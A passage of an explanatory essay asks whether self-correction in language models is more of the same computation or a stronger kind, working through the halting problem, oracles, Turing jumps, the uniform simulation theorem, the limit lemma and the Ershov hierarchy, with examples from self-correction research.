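# Is AI self-correction more of the same computation, or a different kind of process?

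## What self-correction is, and what it means for one computation to be stronger than another

Self-correction in artificial intelligence means a system revising its own earlier answer, plan or program. Researchers study it mostly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They disagree about whether a model that checks and rewrites its answer is only running for longer or is doing something that a single pass could not do even in principle. The dispute draws on computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic about which problems a program can solve at all, and on complexity theory, which adds limits on time and memory.

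In a simple example of self-correction, a user gives a language model three statements, p, q and r, and asks it to make each one true or false so that three conditions hold: p or q is true; p is false or r is true; q is false or r is false. The model answers that all three statements are true. When the user asks it to criticize this answer, it replies that the third condition fails, and it rewrites the answer with r false. In a second round of criticism, the model finds that the second condition now fails. Its third draft makes p and r true and q false, which meets all three conditions.

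Experiments on self-correction follow much the same procedure. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted models for an answer, then a review of that answer, then a new answer based on the review, for up to two rounds. A third draft therefore took more running time than the first, because it required five calls to the model instead of one. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, stayed the same throughout, and the model received no new information about the problem. By the third draft it had a longer text to work from, containing two failed attempts and two criticisms, but it had written all of those itself. Huang and colleagues ask, if a model can correct itself, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?"

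Part of the reply is that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Puzzles like the one above are called satisfiability (SAT) problems. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose them as a test because large ones are hard to solve and a proposed solution is easy to check. However, a program with no language model can also solve the puzzle above, by trying all eight combinations of true and false. So the ease of checking explains why a second look might help, but it doesn't settle whether revision brings a new kind of power.

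### What changes when a system corrects itself

The p, q and r case is an example of intrinsic self-correction, Huang and colleagues' term for self-correction with no new information from outside the model. External feedback is information the system did not have, such as a test result, a tool's output or a person's judgement. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, makes the same distinction between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" feedback.

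A self-correction experiment can easily include external feedback by accident. In some early experiments that reported large gains, the researchers compared each draft with the correct answer and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. The model never saw the correct answer, but the decision to stop depended on information the model lacked, so it was external feedback. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the gains vanished.

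Writers also differ on what a system must revise to count as self-correcting. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that refine a model's responses while the model is in use. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, also includes corrections made during training. In the p, q and r case, only the output changes, and the next user gets the same model. Other systems revise a stored program. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Lu (2026) discusses in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, rewrites the code of software agents, archives the variants and tests them on benchmarks, while the underlying language models stay frozen. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the model may respond differently to the same prompt on its first attempt. It often brings in outside information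 too, such as new examples or people's ratings, though a model can also train only on its own output.

A fixed system is one whose program, parameters and outside resources are fully specified, including any rules by which it changes itself. A fixed system can therefore change over time. For example, a model that retrains itself every night on its own answers, by a rule its designers wrote at the start, is still a fixed system because the starting description determines everything that follows. Lu's formal account likewise includes the solver, the memory, the stored data, the trainer and even the procedure for making improvements in a single state, which develops under one set of rules. If engineers give this retraining model new laboratory results each morning, however, the description is incomplete until it includes the source of those results.

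### Decidable problems and the halting problem

To ask whether revision lets a system compute more than it already could, we need a definition of what a system can compute. The standard one comes from Alan Turing's 1936 paper. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. This simple machine can imitate any program on any digital computer, and most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that it can carry out any step-by-step procedure. We can therefore use "program" to mean "Turing machine" from here on.

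A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs, such as "is this number prime?" The problem is decidable if a single program halts with the right answer on every input. Primality is decidable, because a program can try every smaller number as a divisor. This method would take impractically long for a number with a million digits, but the definition sets no time limit. It does require one program to handle all inputs. For any single input, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, so the difficulty is in having one method that gives the right answer for every input.

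The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. For example, suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is false, and runs forever if the conjecture is true. Running the program can show that it halts but not that it never will, because a program still running after a century could stop the next day. Gregory Chaitin's lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* points out that the difficulty comes entirely from the lack of a time limit, since you can learn whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year.

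The proof that no program decides the halting problem is short. This version follows Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*:

1. Suppose that some program, H, decides the halting problem. Given any program and any input, H always stops and says correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, q. Its input is the text of a program p, and it runs H to find out whether p would halt if p received its own text as input. If H says yes, q goes into an endless loop. If H says no, q halts at once.
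3. Now run q on its own text. By construction, q halts on q exactly when q does not halt on q. That is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu observe that the word "halt" does not appear in his 1936 paper, and that its machines are meant to run forever, printing digits. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in his 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, because he had proved closely related problems undecidable.

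The theorem rules out a program that is right about every case, but it allows programs that are right about a great many cases, and ever better ones.

### Oracles, layers and the jump

In 1939 Turing considered machines with help. An oracle is an idealised resource that answers every question of one specified kind correctly, and it does so in a single step, however hard the question. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program could settle Goldbach's conjecture by submitting the search program described above and reading off the reply. Nobody knows how to build such a thing. Its use is in comparing problems: if a solution to this one came free, which others would fall? (Machine-learning papers also speak of "oracle labels", by which they mean only the correct answers to the test questions.)

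The computability layer of an oracle A, which Lu writes as C(A), is the set of all yes-or-no problems that a program can decide using A, with no limit on time or memory. An oracle for primality has the same layer as no oracle at all, because a program can work out whether a number is prime without one. The halting oracle has a larger layer, which contains the halting problem as well as everything decidable without an oracle.

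No oracle makes every problem decidable, by the proof just given. If the programs in that proof, including q, can consult an oracle A, every step still holds, so no program with access to A can decide which programs with access to A will halt. This problem is called the jump of A, written A′, and it always lies outside A's layer. With no oracle, the jump is the ordinary halting problem.

The jump of the halting oracle covers programs that themselves consult the halting oracle. One such program takes the text of an ordinary program p and uses the halting oracle to check whether p halts on input 0, then on input 1, and so on, stopping at the first "no". This search halts exactly when p fails to halt on some input, but the halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, and the search is not one of them. No program with a halting oracle can decide, for every p, whether p halts on every input.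 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* places that problem two jumps up from the decidable ones, and describes how repeated jumps give an endless sequence of ever harder problems.

For some pairs of oracles, neither can answer the other's questions, so neither is stronger and the layers can't all be ranked in a single order. Lu also warns against treating a position in this ordering as a score for intelligence or a measure of efficiency.

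### Three senses of "stronger"

In computability theory, one system is stronger than another if its layer contains everything in the other's layer and something more, which means it can decide more problems in principle. People who call a self-correcting model stronger often mean something else. They may mean that it can decide more problems within a limit on time or memory. The problems solvable within a given limit form a complexity class, and a system may reach a larger class without changing layer. Or they may mean that it gets more questions right on some test. A system can be stronger in one of these three senses without being stronger in the others.

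In one of Lu's examples, an agent improves under a time limit but not in principle. The agent has a slow but correct method for a decidable problem, such as primality, and uses its idle hours to store answers in a table, starting from 0 and working upward. If a user will wait only a second for a reply, the agent can handle more inputs as the table grows, and the table can keep growing forever. But the agent could already decide primality on the first day, so the table adds no new problem to its layer. The table might not raise a test score either, if the test uses only numbers beyond the end of the table.

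The SAT experiment is an example of a large gain in practice with no gain in principle. Stav and colleagues had five language models answer SAT puzzles and then revisit their own answers without outside feedback. The accuracy of one model, Mistral Large, rose from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent, and across the models the second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average. But SAT was already decidable by trying every combination. The result also doesn't show that the models can do more within the same budget, because the second look used extra computation. A change of layer would be hard to detect from test scores in any case, because a test has finitely many questions and a program that stores the answer key would get them all right.

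The opposite case, a gain in principle but not in practice, has to be imaginary. Suppose an agent gains access to a halting oracle but uses it only for questions that are explicitly about halting. Its layer is now strictly larger, but the code for its other work is unchanged, so it gets the same score as before on a school arithmetic test.

Three positions on self-correction differ in which of these senses they use. The first is that no amount of correction inside a fixed system lets it compute anything it couldn't already compute. The second is that convergent revision, in which each answer changes only finitely often but no signal marks the last change, belongs to a provably stronger class. This position relies on a classical theorem called the limit lemma. The third is that the answer depends on limits of time and memory, and should be sought in the complexity classes of transformers,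 the type of network inside most language models.

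## The view that correction inside a fixed system is the same computation

The first position rests on the fact that one program can treat another program as data. When a laptop runs a spreadsheet program, the processor follows its built-in rules, and the program is a long string of numbers that those rules act on. An update rewrites the program but leaves the processor's rules unchanged. Defenders of the first position think self-correction works the same way. A system may rewrite its answers, its critic or its method of rewriting, but a single unchanging program can carry out the entire process, so the process can't decide any problem that fixed programs can't.

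This can be called the closure argument because it concludes that a computability layer is closed under self-correction. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) formalizes it as a theorem about systems that can rewrite every part of themselves.

### Putting the whole system into one state

Lu starts by writing down everything in the system that can change. The list includes the solver that produces answers, the software around it, the memory, the stored data, the trainer, the evaluator that criticizes answers, the improver that rewrites the other parts, and a log of what has happened so far. Each item has a finite description, so together they make one long string of symbols, the state. A transition rule, T, turns each state into the next one:

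s(t+1) = T(s(t))

The system may also have an oracle A, which T can consult. A program must be able to work out the starting state from the user's question, a program with access to A must be able to carry out T, and a program must be able to recognize a final state and read the answer from it. Lu allows runs that end badly, such as when a system rewrites itself badly and goes into an endless loop.

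Suppose a user asks such a system whether 91 is prime. The solver divides 91 by 2, 3 and 5, finds that none divides it exactly, and answers yes. The evaluator tries a few more divisors and finds that 7 × 13 = 91. The improver's rule for such cases is to add the missed divisor to the solver's list. The system then rewrites the improver as well, so that in future it makes the solver try every number up to the square root of the input.

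To someone watching this, the system has changed its answer, its method, and its way of changing its method. Each of these changes replaces one piece of text in the state with another. The transition rule finds the program text due to run, follows its instructions, and writes the result back into the state, whether it is a number or a new improver. Turing's 1936 paper described a machine that can run any program from its text.

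### The uniform simulation theorem

The theorem concerns systems that stop on every input. If such a system, with access to an oracle A, always gives the correct yes-or-no answer to some problem D, then D was already in A's layer. The proof builds one program that imitates the system:

1. Given an input x, the program works out the starting state for x.
2. It applies T over and over. Whenever T consults the oracle, the program puts the same question to the same oracle.
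3. After each step it checks whether the state is final. If so, it reads off the answer and stops. If the system never reaches a final state, the program runs forever too.
4. The program and the system therefore give the same output on every input. Since the system always stops with the correct answer to D, the program decides D using A, and that is what it means for D to be in A's layer.

These steps don't require a limit on the number of revisions. The system can generate a thousand candidate solvers, test them, discard most of them, change its rule for choosing among the rest, and determine along the way when to stop. The imitating program doesn't need the number of rounds in advance, because it only keeps checking for a final state. Lu has also checked the simulation of unbounded runs in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

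So no such system can decide the jump of A, the halting problem for programs that use A. Adding further improvers, each improving the one before, does not change this. Lu applies the theorem to the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine may rewrite any of its own software, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the change would be beneficial. The proof searcher is therefore also text in the machine's state.

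The mathematics is old, as Lu acknowledges, and I see no weak step in it, so a critic would have to dispute the premises. The critic could argue that the system draws on outside information, which would make A the wrong oracle, or that the system never stops and announces an answer, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. A critic who claims that a system escapes its programming by rewriting its own rules would have to identify a particular rewrite that no program could carry out.

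### Why it isn't enough that every version is computable

The same conclusion doesn't follow merely from the fact that each version of a self-correcting system is an ordinary program. Ordinary programs can't decide the halting problem, but that alone doesn't rule out a sequence of versions deciding it. The reason this inference fails explains the word "uniform" in the theorem's name.

A hypothetical system receives questions about whether particular programs halt, one at a time. For each question it installs a new solver, which is either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no", and it always installs the right one. Each solver is about as simple as a program can be, yet the system as a whole decides the halting problem. Its power comes from the choice of solver, which no program can make correctly every time.

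One part of Lu's theorem shows that if a program generates a sequence of solvers, each individual solver that always gives an answer stays within the layer. This part doesn't rule out the imaginary system, whose one-line solvers also stay within the layer. The part about the whole process does rule it out, because it counts the procedure for choosing a solver as part of the transition rule. If a program can do the choosing, a program can carry out the whole process. Otherwise, the choices come from another source, which a full description would have to list as a further resource.

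The same test applies to real systems. If engineers decide by hand which version of a model should answer each new kind of question, their decisions are part of the process, and a description of the models alone is incomplete.

### Language models as computable functions

The theorem applies to a language model only if a program can carry out every step the model takes. Boman (2026) describes these steps in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the cycle repeats. The arithmetic has finite precision and every step is an ordinary digital procedure, so a Turing machine could do all of it, one symbol at a time, and produce the same output,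 though far more slowly.

If the model has a time limit, after which it must return whatever it has written, it is a computable function with an output for every prompt. Lu concludes that adding such a model as an oracle leaves the layer unchanged, because a program can run the model instead of consulting the oracle. An oracle for primality leaves the layer unchanged for the same reason. This holds for a model of any size, even if a second model acts as the critic.

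Suppose a model replies "yes" or "no" to every question of the form "does this program halt?" A program can compute those replies by running the model, but no program can compute the correct answers to all these questions, so the model must get some wrong. It must get infinitely many wrong, because a programmer could fix a finite number of errors by attaching a list of corrections, and the result would decide the halting problem. If the model revises its answers for a hundred rounds and then stops, a program can still compute its final answers, so infinitely many of them are also wrong. Revision might still remove almost all the errors that anyone would ever come across.

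Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Every yes-or-no problem over a finite set of prompts is decidable, because a large enough table could hold all the answers. The closure argument is therefore nontrivial only for an idealized system with no limit on its inputs or storage. This doesn't weaken the argument, because the idealized system has more resources than a real model.

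### Reasoning tokens as stored state

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and a good deal of their self-correction happens there. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains what this text does for the model by comparing the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. Anything that carries over from one interval to the next has to be on the board.

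In their notation, M is the model, S(k) is the text after k steps, and ⊕ means adding a token to the end:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

This has the same form as Lu's transition rule, with the text as the only part of the state that changes. Models cache some intermediate results to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute all of them from the text. In the p, q and r puzzle, the same function M produced the first draft, the criticism and the second draft, which are successive parts of S. If software always adds the same request for a review after the first draft, that request is part of the fixed system too.

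Levy and colleagues also warn against reading the text as a report of the computation behind it. Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A function that adds one number per call needs the earlier numbers as input, but the list doesn't show how the function combines them. A different function could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. Similarly, they suggest, when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might encode something other than reconsideration.

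*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), an essay on the rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves, makes a related argument. According to Boggia, when a model writes "wait, let me reconsider", the phrase becomes part of the context and makes other lines of reasoning more probable in the tokens that follow. Boggia argues that no internal module for changing one's mind switches on, but offers no measurements of a model's internals to support this account. The essay's experiments count how often models use the figure in their prose.

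The closure argument doesn't depend on the claim. If researchers found a module for changing one's mind, it would be part of the model's parameters, and the simulation would include it. The claim also doesn't show that the correction is fake. Every token a model writes affects later tokens by changing their probabilities, and this is also how a model completes a valid proof. Boggia accepts that the phrase can lead to better answers.

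Researchers can test whether a written correction affects the final answer. Boman proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of inserted reasoning: its own, a correct version, a slightly corrupted version, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the corrupted version led to worse answers than the correct one, that would be evidence that the model was using the content, but Boman has no results yet.

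Boman also objects, fairly, to the unqualified claim that reasoning tokens leave a model's computational class unchanged. The closure argument compares a whole loop of calls with everything that programs can do, not with a single call. One call does a limited amount of work, so a model that writes down intermediate results may solve problems that no single call can. This is a gain in complexity class, but the layer stays the same.

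### Random sampling

Lu's theorem covers deterministic systems, but chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A critic might therefore say that the theorem leaves out a source of novelty that self-correction depends on.

Most software generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The formula and the seed can go into the state, and Levy and colleagues treat the seed as part of the call to the model. But a system could take its random numbers from physical noise. Lu counts an infinite supply of such numbers as an additional oracle, so this case needs a different theorem.

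In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro (1956) asked whether a machine with a random element could do anything that a deterministic machine could not. As Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone (2024) explain in *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes*, the four attached a device to a Turing machine that prints 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, each time independently. They considered the sets for which such a machine outputs every member with probability above one half and everything else with probability one half or less. If p is a computable number, a deterministic machine can list the members of any such set.

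The idea is easiest to see for yes-or-no problems and a fair coin. Suppose a program that tosses coins gives the right answer to every input with probability above one half. A deterministic program can replace it by running it for n steps on every possible sequence of n tosses and counting the answers. It does this for n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, until more than half of the sequences give the same answer, which it returns. The share of sequences that give the right answer must eventually pass one half, because the probability of that answer is above one half and each run that reaches it does so after finitely many tosses. The share that give the wrong answer never can, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the deterministic program always stops with the right answer.

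A model that samples a draft and a criticism, revises, and takes a majority vote over many attempts is a program of this kind. If it is right more than half the time on every input, some deterministic program is always right. The theorem also holds relative to an oracle, as *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) notes, so the same reasoning works in higher layers.

The probability p has to be computable, because otherwise the coin could act as an oracle. If the binary digits of p encoded the answers to the halting problem, a machine could toss the coin many times, estimate p more and more closely, and read off the digits. Language models meet this condition because their token probabilities come from finite-precision arithmetic.

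Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the translation of a 1971 dissertation, points out that the theorem covers only tasks with one specific right answer. Randomness does help with some tasks that accept many different outputs, such as producing an infinite sequence of bits that no program could produce. As Rumyantsev and Shen (2013) observe in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, a machine can do this with probability 1 by printing its random bits. This exception doesn't help the case for self-correction, because the machine succeeds on its first attempt, without revision. And where the task is to find a finite answer that a program can check, such as a solution to a satisfiability puzzle, a deterministic program can find one whenever it exists by trying every possibility in turn.

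### How much can improve inside one layer

Lu uses the agent that stores answers during its idle hours to show how much a system can improve without changing layer. Suppose the agent tests whether a number is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root. For a 30-digit prime, this can take about 10¹⁵ divisions, or more than eleven days at a billion per second. If the agent has already stored the answer in a table arranged by digits, it can find it in about thirty steps.

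Suppose also that users allow the agent a certain amount of time per digit. (A fixed limit per number, such as one second, would eventually stop the agent's progress, because just reading a long enough number would take longer than that.) Call the agent version t once its table covers every number up to t. Each version can answer at least as many questions in time as the one before, and the improvement never ends. Yet one short program can simulate every version. Given a number n and a version t, it builds the table up to t, looks for n there, and uses division if n is missing.

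A table of all the 30-digit numbers would need about 10³⁰ entries, so caching wouldn't get the agent that far in practice, but better methods did. In the 1970s, as Antonelli and colleagues recount, John Gill cited primality tests that used random choices and were faster than any deterministic test then known. Gill also found a problem that a one-tape machine with a coin can solve faster than any one-tape machine without one. So randomness can speed up computation even where it makes no new problem decidable. The deterministic replacement in the 1956 argument has to go through every sequence of coin tosses, and the number of sequences doubles with each toss. An agent that discovered one of the fast tests and rewrote its solver to use it would gain far more than the caching agent, while staying in the same layer.

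The theorem also doesn't estimate how much revision will improve a model's accuracy on a test, or how quickly. Accuracy depends on the model's current state, the time and computing power available, the questions it receives and the help it has. Lu says outright that a proof of closure can't show that the gains from revision will be small.

Changes within a layer could be very large, because even the lowest layer contains problems that people find extremely hard, such as whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most a million symbols in a given formal system. A program can decide this by checking every string up to that length, though it would never finish in practice. A system that went from failing school algebra to finding short proofs of famous conjectures would still be in the layer where it started.

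## The view that convergent revision is a stronger kind of computation

The closure argument covers systems that stop and deliver an answer, while the second position is about systems that give an answer early, never stop working, and replace the answer whenever further work gives a reason to. The output of such a system is the answer it eventually keeps. Such a system can end up right about every case of the halting problem, which no program that stops can decide.

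A simple program, here called the halting guesser, does this. It takes a program p and an input for p. In round 1 it runs p on that input for one step, in round 2 for two steps, and so on forever. After each round it prints "halts" if p has halted by then, and "does not halt" otherwise.

If p halts at its seventh step, the guesser prints "does not halt" six times, then "halts" in round 7 and every later round. If p runs forever, the guesser prints "does not halt" in every round. For any p, the guesser changes its answer at most once and settles on the correct one, so its final answers solve the halting problem.

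This doesn't contradict the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. A program can easily compute the guess for any particular round. For round 6, it runs p for six steps and reports the guess. But no program can work out the final guess for every p and then stop. After six rounds, both cases above have produced six lines of "does not halt", so a reader can't tell from the output which case it is.

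The guesser also has no ability that ordinary programs lack. It runs p and watches, and anyone who ran p on a laptop would know just as much at each moment. The gain comes entirely from defining output differently. A halting program's output is what it has printed when it stops, while the guesser's output is the guess it never revises. The theorems that follow from the second definition are sound, but they will not impress someone who rejects that definition.

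### Trial and error

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* made this idea precise. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens to the notion of a decision procedure after two changes. The procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times, and nobody needs to be able to tell when it has finished. The formal definition uses a computable function f(x, y), where x is the input and y is the number of the round. A yes-or-no problem P is a trial and error predicate if, for every x,

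- when the right answer is yes, f(x, y) equals 1 from some round onward;
- when the right answer is no, f(x, y) equals 0 from some round onward.

Convergent revision solves exactly the limit-computable problems. The last change to the answer can come in round 7 for one input and round 10¹⁰⁰ for another, and the definition of convergent revision doesn't require any way to predict when the last change will come.

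Putnam called this deciding by "empirical" means. If we always assume the latest answer is correct, we make finitely many mistakes and end up with the right answer, though we are never sure that we have reached it. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, described the same thing as an infinitely long decision procedure. It generates guesses forever and solves a problem "in the limit" if all the guesses after some finite point are correct and the same. Peter Kugel later built an account of intelligence on this idea.

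Gold also applied the idea to learning. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, Ambainis's survey of the field that grew out of that work, compares two kinds of learner. Each sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of an unknown function and must produce a program that computes it. One may revise its program as often as it likes, provided it eventually settles on a correct one. The other may wait as long as it likes but can propose only one program.

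A learner is more powerful if it can revise its conjectures. Suppose the unknown function is zero everywhere except at finitely many places. A learner that can revise always conjectures that the values seen so far are followed by zeros. It changes its conjecture only when a new nonzero value turns up, which happens finitely many times, and after the last one its conjecture is correct. A learner allowed only one conjecture must make it after seeing finitely many values, but another function of this kind starts with the same values and later has a nonzero value that the conjecture misses. Both learners receive the same data, so the difference isn't due to extra information.

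### The limit lemma

A problem is limit-computable, meaning that convergent revision can solve it, if and only if some program can decide it with a halting oracle. Joseph Shoenfield published this central theorem in 1959, and logicians call it the limit lemma. *The Limit Lemma* (2022), a set of Dartmouth lecture notes, proves it in two halves.

The first half shows that a halting oracle can find the final answer of any convergent revision process:

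1. Take a convergent process g, where g(x, s) is its answer to input x in round s.
2. For each round s, write a small search program that computes g(x, s), g(x, s+1), g(x, s+2) and so on, and halts as soon as two neighbouring answers differ. It halts if the process still has a change to make after round s, and otherwise runs forever.
3. Submit the search program for round 0 to the halting oracle, then the one for round 1, and so on, until the oracle replies "does not halt". That reply must come, because the answer changes only finitely often.
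4. The process makes no changes after that round, so g(x, s) is its final answer. Print it and stop.

The second half shows that convergent revision can imitate any program that uses a halting oracle:

1. Take a program P that decides some problem with the help of the oracle. The imitation has no oracle, so it replaces the oracle's replies with those of the halting guesser.
2. In round s, run P for s steps. Whenever P submits a question about whether some program q halts, run q for s steps and reply "yes" if it has halted and "no" if it hasn't.
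3. If P reaches an answer within its s steps, print it. Otherwise print "no" for the time being.
4. To see that the printed answers converge, consider P's real run with a true oracle. It ends after finitely many steps, so it includes finitely many questions, and every program in those questions that halts at all does so after some finite number of steps. Choose a round number larger than all of these numbers.
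5. From that round on, the reply to P's first question is correct, so P goes on to the same second question as in the real run, gets a correct reply to that too, and so on to the end. The imitation prints the right answer in that round and every later one.

In the early rounds of step 2, a false reply can send P to questions it would never have reached with a real oracle, and the answer it prints may be worthless. These errors don't affect the final answer, because each round restarts P from the beginning with better replies.

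The lemma holds at every level. Convergent processes that can consult an oracle A can solve exactly the problems decidable from A′, the jump of A. Lu points out that this describes the whole class of problems, and that many individual convergent processes gain nothing. For example, a process that revises its answers to satisfiability puzzles and eventually gets them all right has solved a problem that was already decidable.

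The lemma also sets an upper limit. For example, convergent revision can't decide whether a program halts on every input, because that problem is two Turing jumps above the computable problems and one limit reaches only the first jump.

### How much each change of answer adds

There are many intermediate cases between a program that never changes its answer and one that may change it any finite number of times. Putnam considered programs that change their answer at most k times, where k is the same for every input. Logicians now call the resulting classification the Ershov hierarchy, after Yuri Ershov. By convention the first answer is always "no", so a program that is allowed no changes can only answer "no". With one change, it can solve the halting problem.

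A process that can change its answer twice can solve problems that a process limited to one change can't. One example is deciding whether exactly one of two programs, p and q, halts. A process can run both, starting with the answer "no", switching to "yes" when one halts, and switching back if the other halts too. An argument like the halting proof shows that one change isn't enough. Suppose a guesser that starts with "no" can handle every such pair with at most one change. Let p halt at once. Let q run the guesser on the pair p and q, and halt if the guesser ever switches to "yes". (A standard construction allows q to refer to its own text.) If the guesser never switches, only p halts, so "no" is wrong. If it does switch, q halts too, so the right answer is "no", but the guesser has already used its one change.

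When the question is whether an odd number of three programs halt, the same trap forces a third change. Allowing each additional change therefore makes new problems solvable. *Approximating approximate reasoning* (2021) credits Ershov with the general theorem that the hierarchy never collapses, and Putnam and Gold with the idea of counting changes.

Putnam also showed that the problems solvable with some fixed number of changes are the combinations, using "and", "or" and "not", of problems that each need only one change. In a note added to the paper, Putnam reports a theorem of Hartley Rogers that describes them another way, as the problems a program can decide by submitting a fixed number of questions to a halting oracle in one batch, so that no question can depend on the answer to another.

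At the next level, the number of changes allowed can depend on the input. *On New Notions of Algorithmic Dimension, Immunity, and Medvedev Degree* (2022) defines this level by requiring a computable function that bounds the number of "mind changes" for each input. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of programs in a list halt, and the list can be any length, the bound is the length of the list. Some limit-computable problems lie beyond even this level because no program can compute such a bound for them.

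Limiting the number of changes is different from limiting the number of rounds. Self-correction experiments usually limit the rounds, so the closure argument applies to them and nothing new becomes decidable. The halting guesser changes its answer at most once, but the change may come in any round, which is enough to make its final answers uncomputable.

### Limits inside limits

The problem that was out of reach for one limit, whether a program p halts on every input, is within reach of two. Let g(p, m, s) be 1 if p halts on each of the inputs 0, 1, …, m within s steps, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute g by running p. Now take the limits one at a time:

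lim (m → ∞) lim (s → ∞) g(p, m, s)

In the inner limit, m stays fixed and the number of steps grows. This limit is 1 if p halts on all inputs up to m, and 0 if not. In the outer limit, m grows. If p halts on everything except input 5, the inner limits are 1 for m from 0 to 4 and 0 from m = 5 onward, so the outer limit is 0. If p halts on every input, all the inner limits are 1, so the outer limit is 1.

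A single process cannot do the same by letting m and s grow together, with round t computing g(p, t, t). Suppose p takes 2n + 1 steps on input n. It halts on every input, so the correct answer is yes. But round t gives p only t steps on input t, which needs 2t + 1, so the process prints 0 in every round and converges to the wrong answer. A different schedule would give the right answer for this p, but the limit lemma implies that no schedule works for all programs.

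Lu applies the limit lemma repeatedly to prove the general rule that a process with k nested limits solves exactly the problems decidable after k jumps. The rule long predates the interest in self-correcting AI. In *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, Schubert (1974) used iterated limits to study the search for programs that fit a description. In *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) showed that repeating Gold's limit operation yields every level of the arithmetic hierarchy above the first.

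Some AI systems revise at several levels, with a critic that reviews a draft, a second critic that reviews the first critic's method, and so on. These levels do not correspond to nested limits, so a thousand of them would not reach the thousandth jump. In a nested limit, the outer process uses the final values of inner processes that never end. A second critic in a real system uses whatever the first critic has written when it stops, perhaps after fifty rounds. In the notation above, it receives g(p, m, 50), which a program can compute, rather than the limit over s. A thousand levels of this kind are therefore one long program, and the simulation theorem covers them.

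Lu discusses Metaⁿ, a system of this sort that repeatedly builds new solver layers on top of earlier ones and uses a convergence test to decide how many to build. A test that stops the system when its results level off is an ordinary stopping rule, so it doesn't make the process a limit. Lu observes that "a layer in an agent architecture is not automatically a limit operator".

### The application to self-correcting AI

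Lu applies the limit lemma to self-improving agents, distinguishing an agent that halts with an answer from one that keeps guessing forever but eventually stops changing its guess. An ordinary program could have produced any of the individual guesses, but the answers the second agent settles on may solve a problem that no ordinary program can decide. This result is compatible with the simulation theorem in the same paper because that theorem describes systems that stop, while this result describes what unending processes converge to.

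A mathematical assistant could in principle apply the halting guesser to a search for proofs. Asked whether a conjecture has a proof in some formal system, it answers "no" at first and keeps searching. If it finds a proof, it switches to "yes" permanently. With unlimited time and storage, its final answers would be right for every conjecture. For the usual formal systems of mathematics, no program that always stops can match that.

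Real self-correcting models fall short of this in at least two ways. They stop, usually after a few rounds, and if their memory has a fixed size, running forever would not help. A deterministic system with fixed memory has finitely many possible states, so it eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from then on. If its answers converge, the answer at that point is the final one. A program with more memory could run the system until a state recurs, output the answer and stop. Convergent revision can therefore go beyond what halting programs do only if its storage can grow without limit.

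The theorem also gives no special role to criticism. The halting guesser never checks its previous answer for mistakes, and it would work just as well without storing its earlier guesses, because it computes each new one from scratch. The extra strength comes from never having to stop, so a process that reflects on its work has no advantage in this respect over one that only keeps searching. The limit lemma alone therefore doesn't show that self-correction in particular is powerful.

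Lu writes that the paper's applications "do not assign measured Turing degrees to deployed systems". A Turing degree is a position in the ordering of oracles by what they make decidable. The limit lemma also does not show that any particular AI converges. A model could keep switching between two answers and never reach a final one.

### Logical induction

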